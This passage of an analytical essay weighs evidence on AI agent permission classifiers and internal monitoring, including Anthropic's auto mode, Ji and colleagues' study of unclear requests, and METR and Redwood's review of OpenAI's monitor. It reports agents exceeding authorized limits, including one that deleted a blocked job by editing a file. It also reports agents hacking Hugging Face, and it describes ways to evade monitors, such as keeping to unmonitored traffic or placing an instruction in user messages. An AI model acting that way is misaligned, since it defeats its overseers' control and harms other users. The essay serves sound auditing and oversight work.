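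Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them before starting work, so people evidently do exercise judgment when asked about something larger than a single command. The study therefore compares auto mode with a weak form of human review, and it can't show that software generally supervises agents better than people do. It is still the right comparison for Anthropic's decision, because auto mode was replacing that form of review. Some users had even less review, since 25% of interactive sessions already started with permission checks bypassed.

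A more serious gap in the evidence is that Anthropic doesn't give the share of safe commands that auto mode would have blocked in the same sessions. A filter that blocked every command would have caught 100% of the dangerous ones, so readers can't tell from the 89% alone whether the classifier distinguishes dangerous commands from safe ones.

An outsider could repeat the human half of the study cheaply, because she wouldn't need 1,053 people to detect a difference this large. If seven out of 50 testers refused the command, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 6% to 27%, far below 89%. Hiring 50 testers for an hour each at $100 an hour would cost $5,000. She would have to write her own dangerous commands, but that would also test whether the result depends on the ones Anthropic used.

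The classifier's half is harder to check, because Anthropic doesn't offer auto mode separately or release its source code. *Ajar* (2026), a study of how much different defenses let agents do, had to measure it inside Claude Code. The researchers put an instruction in the system prompt that made the agent propose an action they had chosen, then recorded whether auto mode allowed it. When they put the same instruction in the user's message, auto mode allowed every action they tried. The classifier reads the user's messages, so it may have treated the instruction as evidence that the user wanted the action. An outside tester can therefore get almost any result she wants by changing where she puts the instruction.

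*Ajar* also has no result for one kind of action, because the agent never proposed it. A tester with gray-box access could avoid both problems by submitting actions directly to the classifier.

### The flagged sessions

From May to June 2026, Anthropic also examined real users' sessions that its safety pipeline had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm, and separately for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity score of 7 means harm comparable to deleting rows from a live database.

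Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a harmful action of severity 7 or more that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Anthropic says the gap held at every severity level it tested.

In one respect this is the most relevant evidence Anthropic has, because it concerns real work and real damage. But the percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not all sessions, so they depend on what the pipeline flags. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, 24 of which did serious harm, and the pipeline flagged all 24. If it flagged 381 manual sessions and 1,000 auto-mode sessions in total, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though auto mode prevented no serious harm. This could happen if, for example, the pipeline tended to flag sessions in which the classifier had blocked something.

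Users also chose their own mode, and those who follow Anthropic's advice to review high-stakes changes personally will do their riskiest work in manual mode. Manual sessions would then contain more serious harm even if both kinds of review worked equally well.

The conclusion may still be right. It fits the study with paid testers, where neither problem arises because people and auto mode judged the same commands. But an outsider can't repeat the analysis, and Anthropic hasn't published the numbers needed to assess it: how many sessions there were in each mode, how many the pipeline flagged, and why. Anthropic could publish these totals without revealing anything about individual customers. An auditor could go further by grading a random sample of the sessions that the pipeline did not flag.

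### Apollo Research's retest

Apollo Research's two-week test of the classifier comes closest to an outside check on a filter. Apollo used synthetic attacks that covered data theft, safety-related threats and a broad set of other failures. Between the two rounds of testing, Anthropic improved the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about what it was protecting, such as whether a code repository was public. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

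Both figures combine the attacks that Apollo had shown to Anthropic with the ones it had held back, which are the fairer test. If the old version also missed 12% of the held-back attacks, the new version missed about 7.8% of them (half of the 12% that the old version missed, plus 2% of the 88% that it caught). That is close to the combined figure of 7%, so the improvement doesn't seem to come mostly from the examples Anthropic had seen.

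An outsider could write her own attacks and try them on the current classifier. She couldn't reproduce the drop in the miss rate from 12% to 7%, because she would need Apollo's attacks and the old classifier, and Anthropic runs the classifier. Anthropic warns that the attacks are more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted, so 7% isn't the miss rate in ordinary use.

### Requests with unclear limits

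In April 2026, an independent team, Ji, Li and colleagues, published a much less favorable result for auto mode in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They studied well-meaning requests that don't spell out their limits, with no attackers involved. For example, a user might ask an agent to "cancel my stale job for ticket 4812" on a computing cluster that also runs other people's jobs. The agent should cancel only that job.

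The test used 128 requests across four tasks: deleting old code branches, canceling jobs, restarting services and deleting stored files. Within each task, the requests varied in how explicit they were, how many items they seemed to cover, and whether they concerned a test system or a live one. Fixed rules determined which items the user had authorized the agent to touch. The agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in auto mode, ran in isolated containers with imitation versions of the usual command-line tools.

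The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something, and 142 of them went beyond what the user had authorized. Auto mode allowed 115 of those 142, a miss rate of 81.0% (95% confidence interval: 73.8% to 87.4%).

Part of this comes from a deliberate gap in what the classifier checks. Auto mode lets an agent edit files in the project folder without consulting the classifier, on the reasoning that a developer can review such edits through version control. When the agent couldn't find the usual tool for canceling a job, it sometimes edited the file that listed the jobs instead. In one example, the classifier blocked a command to cancel someone else's job, but the agent removed the same job from the file without any check. Of the 142 unauthorized actions, 51 were file edits of this kind.

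Whether these edits matter outside the experiment depends on how a company stores its data. Most of the unauthorized edits were to a list, and deleting a line from a list doesn't usually delete a file in cloud storage. But Ji and colleagues point out that some companies control their infrastructure through files in a project folder, where an edit can have the same effect as a command.

The gap explains only part of the result. The classifier checked the other 91 unauthorized actions and allowed 64 of them (70.3%). It also blocked 22 of the 69 authorized actions it checked (31.9%), so a stricter threshold would stop more unauthorized actions but also block more legitimate work.

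One likely reason is that the classifier doesn't see tool outputs, including the list showing who owns each job. A command to cancel a single job looks routine if you don't know the job belongs to a colleague. Hiding tool outputs from the classifier protects against prompt injection but makes it harder to catch harmful actions like this one, and a test using only prompt injections wouldn't reveal that weakness.

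Auto mode made little difference to users on these tasks. The agent completed 32.8% of them safely, compared with 29.7% when it ran without permission checks. The gap is four requests out of 128, with one run each, so it could easily be chance.

### Why 81% and 17% don't conflict

Anthropic had reported a miss rate of 17%. Ji and colleagues found 81%, but they say the two figures aren't directly comparable. Anthropic measured real cases in which an agent had gone too far while trying to help, whereas Ji and colleagues built difficult cases that placed authorized and unauthorized items side by side under similar names. The 81% also includes file edits that the classifier never saw, so 70.3% would be the closer comparison even if the cases were alike.

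False alarm rates differ just as much. Anthropic reported that the classifier blocked 0.4% of safe actions in real use, whereas it blocked 31.9% in this study. The 0.4% figure partly fills the gap in the study with paid testers, because a filter that blocked nearly everything would have a much higher rate.

The same classifier, in several versions, now has four published miss rates.

| What the classifier judged | Share it missed |
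| --- | --- |
| Apollo's synthetic attacks, after Anthropic's improvements | 7% |
| Clearly dangerous commands in the study with paid testers | 11% |
| Agents going too far in real use | 17% |
| Actions beyond the limits of an unclear request | 70.3% |

All four figures could be accurate. A buyer should ask which kind of mistake is most likely in her own work. For example, an engineer who lets an agent clean up a shared cluster has more reason to worry about the last than the first.

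The study has weaknesses. A Claude model judged which actions were unauthorized. A person who checked 50 of its judgments agreed with 44, and reversing the six disputed ones would lower the miss rate only from 81.0% to 79.6%. The study used only one model and four artificial tasks, with one run per request. Anthropic has also changed the classifier since April.

But anyone can check whether the changes helped, because Ji and colleagues published their code and all 128 requests. All the runs together cost $16.09 and took a little over six hours. This result is by far the easiest of these to repeat, and the only one an outsider could verify for less than the price of a subscription.

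### What the vendors disclose

Anthropic's account of auto mode includes product versions, settings, numbers of attempts and several warnings about how to read the results. It leaves out the attack scenarios, the dangerous commands and the number of flagged sessions. Most of the criticisms above depend on details that Anthropic published.

VentureBeat's comparisons showed that OpenAI and Google have given outsiders less information for checking their claims. An outsider could test GPT-5.5 on the one surface for which OpenAI gave a score, but could not infer from that score how the product performs on other surfaces. Google's claims of improvement over its earlier models are even harder to check, because an outsider would have to run the older model in its original configuration.

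More disclosure also makes it easier to notice when a claim is broader than its evidence. On October 22, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. In the same update, it said its August data was specific to Claude Code. The 89% figure may not apply to other Claude apps, because they may have different tools and receive different kinds of requests.

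### Three weeks inside OpenAI

Customers cannot check claims about what a company does with its own agents, however much they spend. From July 21 to August 11, 2026, OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, examine its internal monitoring system, which is meant to detect when agents used by OpenAI staff act against the company.

The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that each organization sent one researcher, who could read internal code and documents and talk to some of the technical staff. OpenAI employees accompanied the researchers on site, and the researchers worked on OpenAI's devices, which "never left the premises".

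The researchers estimated that 75% to 94% of traffic from OpenAI's internal agents was eligible for monitoring, according to the broadcaster CNA. The estimate covers agents running on models at least as powerful as GPT-5.5. They also found several flaws that could have let an agent escape monitoring or exceed its restrictions.

If OpenAI had claimed that it monitors its internal agents, the estimate would contradict that claim for between 1/17 and 1/4 of the traffic and support it for the rest. That range is wide for people with access to the source code, which suggests that OpenAI itself might not have had an exact figure.

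A monitor can miss misbehavior even in the traffic it covers. If it detected 90% of the misbehavior there, a figure invented for illustration, and misbehavior were spread evenly across all traffic, it would catch between 68% and 85% overall. An agent trying to avoid detection would be caught less often by keeping to the traffic that the monitor didn't cover.

The figures describe the system on or before July 21, and OpenAI was already expanding it during the review. OpenAI says it has since patched the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood haven't verified this. Checking the patches would require renewed access to OpenAI's systems, whereas an outsider can retest a fix to a public product.

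Access of this kind can also show that a bad result is less alarming than it looks. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors its agents. Playing a misbehaving AI, the researcher got past the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had also been able to read the researcher's notes and planning. METR concluded that it would be very hard for current models to do the same. Someone who saw only the successful evasion could easily have reported that Anthropic's monitoring doesn't work.

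### Redactions and trade secrets

OpenAI received a 61-page report on the pilot. METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary, from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information. Unlike in some earlier evaluations, they couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system*, which relays a CNBC report, adds that the two groups didn't intend the pilot to make the monitoring system fully transparent to the public. They expect future evaluations to be more open.

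METR had better terms when it investigated a July incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Two METR employees and a Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) opens with a statement that OpenAI made no redactions important to the report's conclusions, other than those the report notes. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) includes a similar statement. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to internal models for that report.

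One commenter on the LessWrong version of the Hugging Face report, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*, argues that a report isn't independent in any sense if its subject can redact it. The commenter adds that OpenAI could punish an unwelcome report by refusing future access.

The point about future access is strong, and no statement about redactions can resolve it. The rest of the argument is overstated, because if an evaluator can say publicly whether the redactions affected the conclusions, readers who trust the evaluator can tell a complete report from a misleading one. The pilot summary comes with no such assurance, so it is good evidence of the problems it describes but very weak evidence that there were no others.

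The companies worry, with reason, that evaluators could carry proprietary information to rivals. METR has examined four competing companies, and its staff may learn things about one that would be valuable to another. A detailed account of an unpatched flaw could also help an attacker.

Brundage and colleagues point to company mergers as an example of how similar risks are managed elsewhere. Selected people study a competitor's confidential records in an isolated environment and take no part in decisions where the information could create a conflict. OpenAI's escorts and locked-down devices serve the same purpose. They are reasonable precautions, but the risk of leaks doesn't justify stopping an evaluator from saying that something important is missing. An evaluator could write "OpenAI removed two findings that affect our conclusions" without revealing any code.

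### What deeper access costs

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits of leading AI companies. They call their cost estimates very uncertain.

| Level | Length | Access | Estimated cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a system through an API, with filters on or off; some internal information | $300,000 to $600,000 |
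| 2, moderate | Months | Gray-box access, internal documents, interviews with staff | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years | White-box access and authority to examine anything | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | All of the above, with tamper-evident records and short-notice inspections | Several million dollars a year |

Even the cheapest of these costs about six times the $52,200 budget for a year of black-box tests at $2 an attempt. For that money, the auditor can switch filters on and off to measure what each one contributes. But at the first level she still relies heavily on what the company tells her, and she probably wouldn't notice if its practice differed from its documents.

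At the second level, auditors would rerun a sample of the company's own tests and check that the model they examined is the one customers get. These checks would deal with two of the main obstacles to replication. Brundage and colleagues recommend this level as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies, but don't consider the third and fourth levels feasible yet.

An auditor can answer many questions about agent products with much less than a full audit. To check the comparison of flagged sessions, an auditor would need the session counts, the flagging rules and a sample of logs, but not the model's weights or years of monitoring. A company could buy that check on its own for much less than an audit of the whole organization.

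### Who would have to open up

The access described here has so far depended on companies' consent. UA.News reports that in September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators access similar to that of employees. A promise like this leaves open which questions the evaluators may ask and what they may publish, and the pilot suggests that those terms matter as much as the access.

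Brundage and colleagues note that the risks they want auditors to examine largely match those in California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, and the EU's AI Act and code of practice. These risks include cyberattacks, model theft and serious unintended behavior. A customer's agent obeying instructions in a stranger's email could count as serious unintended behavior if the consequences were bad enough, but a company could pass a thorough audit of catastrophic risks without anyone measuring how often its agents do this.

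Outside audits may not cover smaller vendors, many of which build a harness around someone else's model. Brundage and colleagues count such a company as a frontier developer if its harness significantly extends what the model can do and the resulting system is no more than a year behind the best, so their proposed audits could cover a company like Cognition. The EU code's protections for outside evaluators concern the most capable models, so they are less likely to apply to small vendors.

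A $300,000 audit is a minor expense for OpenAI but could exceed a startup's entire security budget, so the startup's customers will probably have to rely on black-box tests by independent researchers. The startup could make those tests more useful at little cost by publishing its version history, letting testers see its filters' decisions, and keeping old versions available for a few months.
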